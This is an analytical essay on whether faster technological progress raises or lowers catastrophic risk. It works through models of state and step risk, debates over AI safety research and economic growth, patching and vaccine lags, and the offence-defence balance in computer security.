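In Ord's example, the value of bringing all progress forward by a year depends on whether humanity's end has a fixed date or also comes a year sooner. If it comes sooner, humanity loses a year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears the same music minus one song.

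The historical record can't show whether progress is bringing humanity's end closer. Historians can document how progress has made lives longer and more prosperous, but their evidence would look the same either way. Ord doesn't conclude that advancing progress is bad, and his argument leaves open that progress may be better than stasis.

A footnote to the essay adds a third possibility and links it to the distinction between state risk (danger from waiting) and step risk (danger from each new step). If all the danger is step risk, advancing progress by a year shifts the whole survival curve a year earlier. The chance of reaching 2060 becomes what the chance of reaching 2061 would have been, and the chance of surviving in the long run stays the same. If the danger is state risk, the hazard curve shifts instead, and the world skips a year of danger.

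Avoiding that danger can be worth losing a year. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, skipping the year removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything that would have come afterwards. If that future would be worth more than a thousand years at today's quality, the gain in safety is larger than the loss of the year.

In the step-risk case, a change in speed may matter to people even if it is neutral for safety. If attackers' yearly chances double along with the speed in the 40-year example, the chance of catastrophe is 18% at either pace. At double speed, catastrophe comes about ten years sooner in those 18% of cases, and people get the benefits of better technology sooner in the other 82%.

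### Where real dangers belong

Nuclear arsenals are mostly a state risk, since a war could start without any new invention. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Faster progress can reduce this kind of risk only if it leads to a way out of the dangerous state. Bostrom suggests that no technology may be able to protect against nuclear explosions, in which case the way out depends on politics.

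New inventions could also make the nuclear danger worse. Since the mid-1960s, each superpower has been able to strike back after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines are hard to find. A technology that made them easy to track would make striking first more tempting. Inventing it would be a single step, but it would mainly raise the yearly risk of war for as long as the submarines stayed easy to track.

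Engineered pathogens involve both kinds of risk. An experiment that creates a dangerous virus carries a step risk because the virus may escape. If the method then becomes widely known, the world enters a dangerous state in which any capable group might use it. Faster progress shortens this period but also helps attackers with their laboratory work, though perhaps not with everything else they need. That would put ζ between 0 and 1, so faster progress would reduce the total risk by less than the simple exposure argument implies.

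How much this helps also depends on how bad the dangerous state is. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people working together for a year could make a biological agent that would kill billions from a single release. He thinks civilisation would then probably be destroyed within a few years, and notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological weapons. Suppose the hazard rate in this state is 50% a year. Even if ζ is zero, cutting the wait for a defence from ten years to five raises the chance of survival only from about 0.7% to 8%. Having the defence before the method became known would be much safer.

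The first superintelligent AI is the standard example of a step risk. McAleese expects that total risk will probably stop rising after the initial spike, because either the catastrophe will have happened or the AI will be able to prevent all other catastrophes. Delaying that AI gives other dangers more time to build up.

The AI systems that come before that event can also be dangerous. Gan's model includes a state risk for the systems in use at any time and a step risk for each advance to a more capable one. A uniform speed-up would shorten people's exposure to the state risk of each system. It would leave step risk unchanged if safety research kept up and if, as Gan assumes, step risk depends only on how far capability advances.

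## Whether protective work speeds up as much as dangerous work

Doubling the speed of all research may not halve the time protection takes to arrive, because protection often depends on steps that faster research doesn't shorten, such as testing a vaccine, installing a software update or agreeing on a law. If attackers face fewer of these delays, the speed-up helps them more.

### Research that has to happen in order

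Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that economic growth in general favours dangerous work over protective work. FAI means "Friendly AI", an advanced AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on whether someone built a Friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one.

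He thought the theory behind a Friendly AI would need deep insights that build on one another, so extra researchers would shorten the work only a little. An unfriendly AI could be cobbled together from pieces that many people can work on at once, and it would gain more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and more computers, so growth speeds up unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI.

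Suppose building an unfriendly AI takes 400 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely, so ten researchers finish it in 40 years. The safety theory takes four insights in sequence, each needing six years of thought, so it is ready in 24 years, 16 years before the AI. If growth doubles the number of researchers on both, the AI takes 20 years, but the theory still takes 24 and arrives four years after the AI.

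A commenter, Wei Dai, gave a version that doesn't depend on how easily the work can be split up. In it, an unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work to build and a friendly one takes 2,000. People do 10 units a year on the unfriendly AI and 1 on the friendly one. With no economic growth, the unfriendly AI is ready in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it is ready in about 35.

Either way, people have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work by the deadline. Faster growth makes things worse here only if something outside the economy would have helped during the lost 65 years. Yudkowsky's main candidate was the movement of people concerned about the problem, and this movement was growing faster than the economy. If safety work grew by 15% a year regardless of the economy, it would be complete in about 38 years, well before the 100-year deadline but slightly after the 35-year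 one. If faster economic growth raised the growth of safety work from 15% to 20%, the work would be complete in 30 years, in time for even the 35-year deadline. Another commenter expected faster economic growth to speed up the movement, but less than proportionally.

Christiano replied that the argument needs a long list of claims to be true together:

- the value of the future depends mostly on whether the first advanced AI is friendly
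- that AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has already begun
- the outcome turns on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable
- the main extra difficulty of that theory is that people have to work on it in sequence
- a 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how far researchers divide up the work

He saw no reason to give any of these more than an even chance of being true, and put the chance that all five are true below 1%. Even if they all were, he guessed that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.002% worse. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of less than about 0.00002%, and he thought the benefit from a lower risk of war alone would be several orders of magnitude larger.

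Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one path to it into many steps and ignoring the other paths. Listing everything a moon landing required would have made the landing look hopeless. He thought the timing claim was irrelevant and that the third and fourth claims were really one. He gave odds of between 5:1 and 10:1 on the first claim, between 2:1 and 4:1 on the combined one, and at least 10:1 on the last. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a chance of roughly 50% to 66%.

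Christiano and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. If Christiano's numbers are right, the effect is too small to be the main consequence of growth. Yudkowsky cared about the effect's direction, and conceded that the many good effects of growth might together outweigh it. A tiny effect in one direction matters to whether faster is safer only if there are no larger effects in the other.

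Christiano proposed some larger ones. He agreed that the effect of growth depends on what it fails to speed up, but the slow things he listed were mostly dangers and setbacks. Ageing, disease and natural disasters don't speed up with growth. Wars, accidents and the depletion of resources do, but less than one-for-one. Most of what people are trying to achieve speeds up fully, so in his view growth helps on balance as long as people are trying to do good things. In the 40-year example, this would mean that attackers' chances less than double when everything else goes twice as fast.

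The researcher Katja Grace raised a more basic objection. She argued that growth should help safety work even if it is harder to divide among people than dangerous work. Without much population growth, a richer economy means that each person gets more done in a lifetime, as if everyone had more hours in the day. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, and fewer newcomers have to start from scratch.

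Her objection changes the result of the invented example. If growth makes each of the ten researchers twice as productive, the AI takes 20 years, but each insight takes only three years, so the theory is ready after 12, again in time. Whether growth hurts serial work therefore depends on whether it adds researchers or makes each one faster, and real growth does both. Grace's argument would also fail if better tools sped up everything except the ability to think and prepare.

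AI systems that do research could change the balance again, because a developer can run many copies at once, which would seem to favour work that is easy to divide. But dangerous research also has steps that must happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how much such limits could slow an explosion in automated research, or whether they could prevent it. It also notes that AI systems could improve quickly in ability and research judgement, which would speed up each step, in addition to the gains from running more copies.

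Results are also easier to check in capabilities work than in safety work. A developer can measure within days whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a model would still behave well if it had the power to do otherwise. Automated research is likely to go fastest where success is easy to measure, so it could speed up capabilities work more than safety work, even if both had the same number of steps.

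### When part of the protection takes a fixed time

Some parts of a protective response take the same calendar time however fast technology moves. These fixed lags can come from biology, as when doctors wait to see whether a drug has delayed side effects, or from people, as when a legislature debates a bill.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 years in the example are a fixed lag and the other 30 are research. If all technical work goes twice as fast, the research takes 15 years and protection is complete after 25. If attackers' yearly chance of causing a catastrophe also doubles, from 0.5% to 1%, X is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the total chance of catastrophe rises from 18% to about 22%. If all 40 years had been research, it would have stayed at 18%.

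In general, if technical work goes m times as fast and attackers' yearly chance rises in proportion, then

X = 0.005 × m × (10 + 30/m) = 0.15 + 0.05m

The research part adds 0.15 at any speed, because faster development means fewer years but more danger in each. The lag adds 0.05 times the speed, measured in multiples of today's, because attackers still have ten years but with better technology.

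In the table's middle column, attackers gain less from the speed-up. Their yearly chance rises with the square root of speed, so doubling the speed raises it by about 41%.

| Speed of technical work | Years until protection is complete | Attackers gain nothing from speed | Attackers' chance rises with the square root of speed | Attackers' chance rises in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
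| Half of today's | 70 | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| Today's | 40 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Twice today's | 25 | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Four times today's | 17.5 | 8% | 16% | 30% |

So even with a fixed ten-year lag, doubling the speed lowers the risk if it raises attackers' yearly chance by less than 60%, from 0.5% to less than 0.8%. Without the lag, the limit was 100%.

Each further increase in research speed also saves less time, because protection takes at least ten years however fast the research goes. That ten-year lag is 25% of the total time at today's speed, 40% at double speed and 57% at four times today's speed.

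### Software flaws

Computer security is one case with measurements, though the risks there are not existential. When someone discloses a flaw in a program, attackers try to write code that exploits it, while the program's maker writes a patch and users install it.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. Google's analysts found that in 2018 attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch's release to exploit a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, reports that by 2025 attackers were routinely exploiting flaws before a patch existed, by an estimated average of seven days.

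Other data also show that attackers exploit flaws soon after they become public. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes research by the security company CrowdStrike on flaws with published demonstration code. Attackers exploited 91% of them within 48 hours, and the fastest attack began after 35 minutes. The figure in the title of *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) comes from another company, Rapid7, and covers the third quarter of 2026.

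Installing patches has not sped up in the same way. Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, CyberScoop reports. Among flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, the share fully patched fell from 38% to 26% across more than 13,000 organisations. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 for others, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Verizon and Moody's used different data, so Moody's higher figures don't show a further slowdown. Moody's used data from February 2026 and warned that attackers may have become faster since.

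An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch is ready for an attack that comes after 63 days. If the attack comes after seven days, the organisation is exposed for 36 days.

Organisations fixed more software flaws in 2025 than ever before, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which gives the security company Qualys's reading of more than a billion patching records it supplied to Verizon. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of cases to fix, counting each affected machine or program separately, had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% the year before.

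Verizon suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to rank flaws, schedule changes and approve them. Such a limit is close to a fixed lag. But much of the recent decline came from the growing number of flaws rather than slower work on each one, so a lag is only part of the explanation. Faster discovery adds to the patching load even when defenders find the flaws. Microsoft, for example, broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026.

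Faster patch-writing can even help attackers while users are still waiting to install the patch, because a patch shows which part of a program was faulty. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google discovered an AI tool built to work backwards from patches to exploits. Attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was available.

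AI is measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are both discovered and exploited, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). But AI does not explain the whole trend. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures.

Organisations may also be able to remove the human part of the lag. Abbasi argues that they should let automated systems install fixes without waiting for approval. Qualys sells products that do this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. However, a bad patch can break a working system, which is why companies have approval steps.

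### Vaccines

Design is already the fast part of developing a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Designing it twice as fast would have saved one day. The US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled.

Testing took up much of the 340 days. The final trial enrolled about 30,000 volunteers, who received two doses 28 days apart. The regulator then wanted two months of safety data on at least half of them. Better laboratory technology could not have shortened these two waits, which total about three months. If everything else had gone twice as fast, the whole process would have taken about 214 days, a reduction of 37% instead of 50%.

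Production and delivery took longer still. At the end of 2021, nearly two years after Moderna designed its vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

But 340 days was much faster than for earlier vaccines, which had often taken ten years or more. The improvement came partly from technology and partly from governments paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Much of the lag therefore depends on money and organisation. People can shorten it in advance by building factories or agreeing on trial plans, but a general speed-up in technology doesn't do this by itself.

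An attacker with a virus also faces a biological delay, because infections take days to pass from one person to the next. Faster research does not shorten that delay for a given virus, but the attacker does not need to run a safety trial.

### When safety improves on its own schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technology takes the chance of long-run survival to zero. They write the hazard rate as the product of two things:

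δ = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2)

A is technology that people can speed up, and in this example more of it always means more danger. The other factor, x, stands for policies and tools that make the world safer. A lower x means more safety, and x falls over time on a schedule that doesn't depend on A.

If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). The total hazard over all time is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more. An acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

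The following table gives a numerical example, with t in decades and the hazard rate scaled to start at 0.1 per decade, or about 1% a year. The slower world has k = 0.5 and the faster world has k = 1.5.

| Time from now | Chance of surviving that long in the slower world | Chance of surviving that long in the faster world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 87% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 84% | 16% |
| 10,000 years | 82% | 0.2% |
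| Forever | 82% | 0 |

The hazard rate falls in both worlds. After a century it is about 0.3% per decade in the slower world and 3% in the faster one. In the faster world it falls too slowly for X to stay finite, but people there would see the danger steadily shrinking and might conclude that they were on the way to safety.

Most accelerations would do much less damage than this. If the slower world's technology follows the same path at twice the speed, so that A = (1 + 2t)^0.5, the chance of catastrophe rises from 18% to about 23%. Survival becomes impossible only if technology's long-run growth outpaces the improvement in safety. If x also doubled in speed, X would halve, as in the models where everything speeds up together.

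The example assumes that safety measures don't respond to technology at all, which is as extreme as assuming they keep up perfectly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then study the opposite case, in which policy adjusts x as technology advances. The same change in technology can be fatal or helpful, depending on which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Whether slow growth leaves people wiser

Institutions and good judgement may be the slowest kind of protection to develop. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik accepts that richer societies tend to be more reflective. But he argues that if a dangerous technology arrives when the world reaches a certain level of wealth, the important questions are how wise people are at that level and whether they would be wiser if they had reached it more slowly.

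Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing so rapidly that they came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts that these could have improved as much as they did over several more centuries. Yudkowsky similarly asked whether people would have been better or worse prepared for advanced AI if the progress made between 1913 and 2013 had taken 90 years instead of 100.

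The answer depends on how much judgement improves with time alone. Suppose it improves by 1% a year regardless of growth, plus 0.5% for every 1% the economy grows, and that the dangerous technology arrives once wealth has quadrupled. At 2% growth a year, that takes about 70 years, and judgement also quadruples. At 4% growth, it takes 35 years, and judgement becomes only 2.8 times as good. Faster growth therefore leaves people with worse judgement when the technology arrives, even though judgement improves more each year.

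Nobody knows how to measure judgement, so these percentages only illustrate the structure of the argument. The medieval case doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of growth, because the centuries since then brought both. Some judgement also comes from experience with a technology, which people can't get by waiting longer for it to arrive.

Tomasik raises the possibility that conditions are unusually good now and could deteriorate with time, for example through a new cold war. If judgement in the example declined by 0.5% a year without growth, people would be 1.4 times as wise by the time wealth had quadrupled at 2% growth, and 1.7 times as wise at 4%, so faster growth would leave them better prepared.

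Tomasik also points out that the answer changes if the development of AI depends on the total amount the world has ever produced instead of its current wealth. A stagnant economy would still develop AI eventually. If moral progress stopped whenever growth did, which he considers unrealistic, its people would be no wiser when AI arrived.

### When slow growth brings conflict

Stagnation may harm judgement. When an economy isn't growing, one group can gain only if another loses. Tomasik cites the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that prosperity and rising incomes go together with stable democracy and peace. This doesn't prove that growth causes democracy or peace, and the evidence on national wealth is easier to interpret than the evidence on growth rates.

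Conflict can speed up dangerous research even while it slows the economy. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter noted that research is a very small part of the world economy, so almost any other change could affect research more than growth does. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would reduce growth, but both governments would spend more on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is small enough for this to happen. Tomasik writes that slower growth would speed up AI development if it caused wars that led to an arms race.

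A weak economy can also restrain an arms race. Tomasik mentions a suggestion that economic weakness might make Russia more willing to agree to disarmament, because its weapons would be harder to afford. Countries need a certain level of wealth to build dangerous weapons, so growth in poor countries could add new competitors. On the other hand, a government short of money might cut risk analysis before it cuts weapons. Tomasik reaches no firm conclusion about which effects are larger.

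A slowdown that affects everything equally may therefore be as rare as a uniform speed-up. In the 40-year example with the ten-year lag, protection takes 70 years if all technical work runs at half speed. If attackers' yearly chance of success also halves, to 0.25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 18% to 16%. But if an arms race keeps dangerous work at its old pace while protective work slows down, attackers' yearly chance stays at 0.5% for all 70 years, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%.

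## Whether defence is favoured, and whether that is enough

Protective work can keep pace with dangerous work and still fail to stop every attack. People who argue for speed often answer that defence is favoured, or will be once technology has advanced far enough. This is a claim about the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The claim can mean several things, and not all of them support faster development.

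### What "favoured" can mean

The most common measure of the offence-defence balance is cost. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If invaders must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3:1 and defence has the advantage. For other kinds of attack, one could compare the cost of doing $1 million of damage with the cost of preventing it.

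Another measure is the chance that an attack succeeds when the two sides have comparable resources. A defender who wins 99 contests out of 100 has the advantage in this sense, whatever each side spent. By a further measure, defence has the advantage if attacks become less likely to succeed when both sides double their budgets.

A cost ratio that favours defence gives little support to the argument for speed, which depends on whether any attacker ever succeeds. Defenders may not buy protection even when it is cheap, and a determined attacker may be willing to spend three times as much as the defender. The argument works only if attackers have a low chance of success in each contest, or a chance that falls as both sides become more capable.

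Using the usual cost ratio also means assuming that it stays the same as spending grows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* If attackers must always outspend defenders 3:1, then $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million, and doubling both budgets changes nothing. But a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the half-wall. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders might have done noticeably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

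They also define each offence-defence balance for a particular kind of attack, goal and set of opponents. Evidence that defenders are winning in computer security is therefore weak evidence about defence against engineered viruses.

### When one loss is final

Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of winning each contest, and losing even one means an existential catastrophe. Their chance of winning 100 contests in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

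| Defenders' chance of winning each contest | Chance of surviving 10 contests | 100 contests | 1,000 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A bank that stops 99 of 100 attacks can absorb the one loss and improve its security afterwards. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe in this way, so a success rate that would be excellent for a bank may be far too low for preventing one.

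Faster development helps only if it reduces the number of contests or improves the defenders' odds. If defenders have a 99% chance of winning each contest, cutting the number of contests from 100 to 50 raises the chance of survival from 37% to about 60%. But if attackers try twice as often in half the time, the number of contests stays the same. Raising the defenders' chance in each contest to 99.5% would help about as much as halving the number of contests.

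If the contests never end, the odds have to keep improving, because any constant chance of losing is eventually fatal.

The figures in the table assume that people know the odds. Suppose instead that they don't know whether defence wins every contest or only 98% of them, and consider the two equally likely. The average chance of winning a contest is still 99%, but the chance of surviving 100 of them is about 57%, because there is a 50% chance that defence never fails.

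### What happens when both sides grow

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of software attacks, growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In the invasion model, attackers can strike at any of ten points along a front. Each point has room for one unit of troops, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength at a point to break through. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers fill as many points as they can. The paper's formula gives these results when the two armies are the same size.

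| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 units | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 units | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 units | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 units or more | 0.5 or more | 0 |

Doubling both armies from one unit to two helps the attackers, but doubling them again to four helps the defenders, who can hold the whole front with five units.

The software model is similar. Attackers and defenders both search a program for flaws, and the attackers want zero-days, which are flaws the defenders don't know about. If each side examines a random fraction f of the program, the attackers find a share f of the flaws, and the defenders miss a share 1 − f of those. The share that only the attackers find is therefore f(1 − f).

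| Fraction each side examines | Flaws that only attackers find | Flaws that attackers find alone or first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 18.75% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 46.9% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Doubling the effort on both sides reduces the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't) only if each side already examines more than a third of the program. When both sides examine very little, they rarely look in the same places, so defenders miss most of the flaws that attackers find. Defenders know about almost all of those flaws once both sides examine nearly everything.

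The last column extends Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as harmless if both sides find it. Suppose instead that attackers find half of these shared flaws first and can exploit them at once. The total they can exploit is then f(1 − f) + f²/2, which never falls as f rises. Finding every flaw protects defenders only if they can fix the flaws before attackers use them, so the patching delays described earlier could remove the whole benefit of better searching.

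A commenter on an essay by the writer Maxwell Tabarrok described a similar simulation, in which attackers and defenders search a grid for flaws. If the grid has only one square, multiplying both budgets makes no difference, because both sides find everything and the outcome depends only on who finds it first. On an endless grid, bigger budgets help only the attackers, because the defenders almost never check the squares the attackers search. The commenter had done little to validate the simulation and offered it as an illustration.

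When a single flaw could cause an irreversible loss, the number of flaws that defenders miss matters more than the percentage they find. If attackers and defenders each found 99% of the flaws in a system with 1,000, attackers would still know of about ten that defenders had missed, or about one if each side found 99.9%. Defenders can therefore be well past the point where growth starts to help them and still be in great danger.

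Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that no new flaws appear. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders, but new flaws help attackers. A uniform speed-up would also make programmers write code faster. If the amount of code and the amount of searching both doubled, each side would still examine the same fraction of the code. The share of flaws that are zero-days would stay the same, but their number would double.

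Some defences never reach the stage where growth helps them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose it fires two at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 4% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 34% if the enemy fires ten missiles and 98% if it fires 100, even though the ship also fires ten times as many interceptors. The ship would need enough interceptors to cover every possible path, but that many would get in one another's way.

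Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work. Their reasoning suggests that measures that protect against many viruses at once, such as cleaning indoor air, would be more likely to reach full coverage than a separate vaccine for each virus an attacker might make.

### What happens when both sides speed up

Several models from 2026 address speed directly, again in computer security. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unfixed flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when someone patches or exploits it. When new flaws, attacks and patches all came four times as fast, the number of flaws in the queue at any moment stayed the same, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If the dangerous period were a quarter as long, the total number of successful attacks would be unchanged. This is the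 case where ζ, the exponent for how strongly yearly danger responds to speed, equals 1.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. In its model, attackers working on a flaw attract more attackers for as long as the flaw stays open. At the model's starting capabilities, attackers exploit each flaw an average of 34 times before a patch closes it. Doubling both sides' capabilities makes that average infinite.

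The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if defenders discover flaws faster than the crowds grow. Before the doubling, the crowds grow at a rate of 0.15 and defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25. Afterwards, the rates are 0.55 and 0.50. Most flaws would still attract a limited number of attacks, but a few would stay hidden for so long that the average would be infinite.

However, this speed-up is only partial. The model holds fixed how often new flaws appear and how quickly each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on, so attackers arrive twice as fast without leaving any faster. If those two rates also doubled, the average would return to 34.

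*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives defenders better prospects. In its model, attackers compare the cost of searching for a flaw with what they would gain by finding it first. They give up once the product of the defenders' discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold. If both rates and the attackers' skill at searching all double, the product quadruples but the threshold only doubles.

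Suppose the product starts at a quarter of the threshold, so attackers succeed half the time. After one doubling they succeed 29% of the time, and after two they give up. But the threshold depends on how much attackers gain for each day they can use a flaw. If faster technology doubles that gain too, the threshold also becomes four times as high, and the attackers' chances don't change. And someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may value success so highly that defenders cannot reach the threshold.

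### Whether technology has changed the balance before

These models allow large changes in the balance between offence and defence, but Tabarrok argues that such changes have been rare in history. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no noticeable change in the frequency or harm of biological attacks.

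In Tabarrok's longest data series, the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air raids. No technology pushed the rate far outside the range it had already covered by 1650. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes them more vulnerable. Invaders, for example, must hold the land they take, and hackers must protect their own computers.

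Commenters replied that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence. Castles favoured defenders until cannons could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War. Changes like these affect whether and how governments fight, so they may not show up in the death rate. Another commenter pointed out that the number of people a lone attacker can kill has risen enormously, whatever has happened to the balance between states.

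The record is also too short to reveal a small chance of existential catastrophe. None has occurred in the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons. If the hazard rate had been 0.5% a year, as in the 40-year example, the chance of surviving those years would have been 67%. Even at 3.7% a year, it would have been about 5%. We therefore can't infer from 80 years of survival whether the world is fairly safe or in serious danger. Any record we can study will also lack such a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to study one that included it.

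Pathogens seem the most likely exception to Tabarrok's pattern. A virus spreads by itself, so a small group could cause damage that would be very expensive to prevent. His explanation for the stable balance also depends on attackers having something to protect, which a doomsday cult may not have.

But a stable balance would also weaken the argument for speed, which depends on protection eventually becoming much better than attack. If the balance never changes, new technology gives no reason to expect the danger to end. Tabarrok's history is therefore stronger evidence that progress won't suddenly favour attackers than that it will make the world safe.

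### Software security in 2025 and 2026

The best news for defenders comes from mathematical proofs that software is free of certain flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs in the libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for flaws by feeding programs many unusual inputs.

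Unlike a search, a proof covers every input within its scope. In the search model, this makes the defenders' f 100% for the kind of flaw it rules out, so attackers have nothing to find however fast they work. The argument for speed depends on results like this, which end the contest over a kind of flaw instead of slightly improving the defenders' odds.

The guarantees are still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 specific ways of running the code, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of a computer. The proofs show that the code won't crash or misuse its memory under those conditions. They don't stop an attacker who has stolen a password, and attackers can turn to software that nobody has verified.

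Automated searching had already found many flaws for defenders. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,400 flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 260 projects between 2016 and 2024. Some took far longer to fix than the typical flaw. In a simulation based on these data, adjusting the patching effort over time cut the average number of unfixed flaws by more than 90% without increasing the total budget. Defenders may therefore be able to gain a lot by organising their work better, even if technology doesn't advance.

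Attackers have gained from AI too. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign that exploited flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and carry out the attacks. The agents took less than four hours to first run code on a victim's system, and the attacker broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers had exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The increase shows that attackers were busier, though part of it could be due to a rise in the number of serious flaws disclosed. The counts don't measure what share of attacks defenders stopped.

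Open-source developers often protect defenders by keeping a new flaw secret until a patch is ready. Faster discovery may also weaken this practice. Schneier quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who relays a colleague's point that AI agents now find flaws too quickly for such secrecy to work. If so, the last column of the search table becomes more realistic than the middle one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It linked AI to faster and larger attacks, but could not determine whether AI had made them more frequent. It also noted that defenders of critical systems find AI tools hard to adopt because there is no standard way to check their quality, while attackers can use unreliable tools freely. However, AI companies can give defenders an advantage by restricting some products to vetted organisations.

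An overall balance would hide large differences between defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations with weak security. In the search model, doubling both sides' effort cuts the share of zero-days from 25% to zero for a company that already examines half of its software. For a company that examines 5%, the share rises from 4.75% to 9%. The same progress can make a large bank safer and a small hospital less safe. The paper also cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help them design products with fewer flaws.

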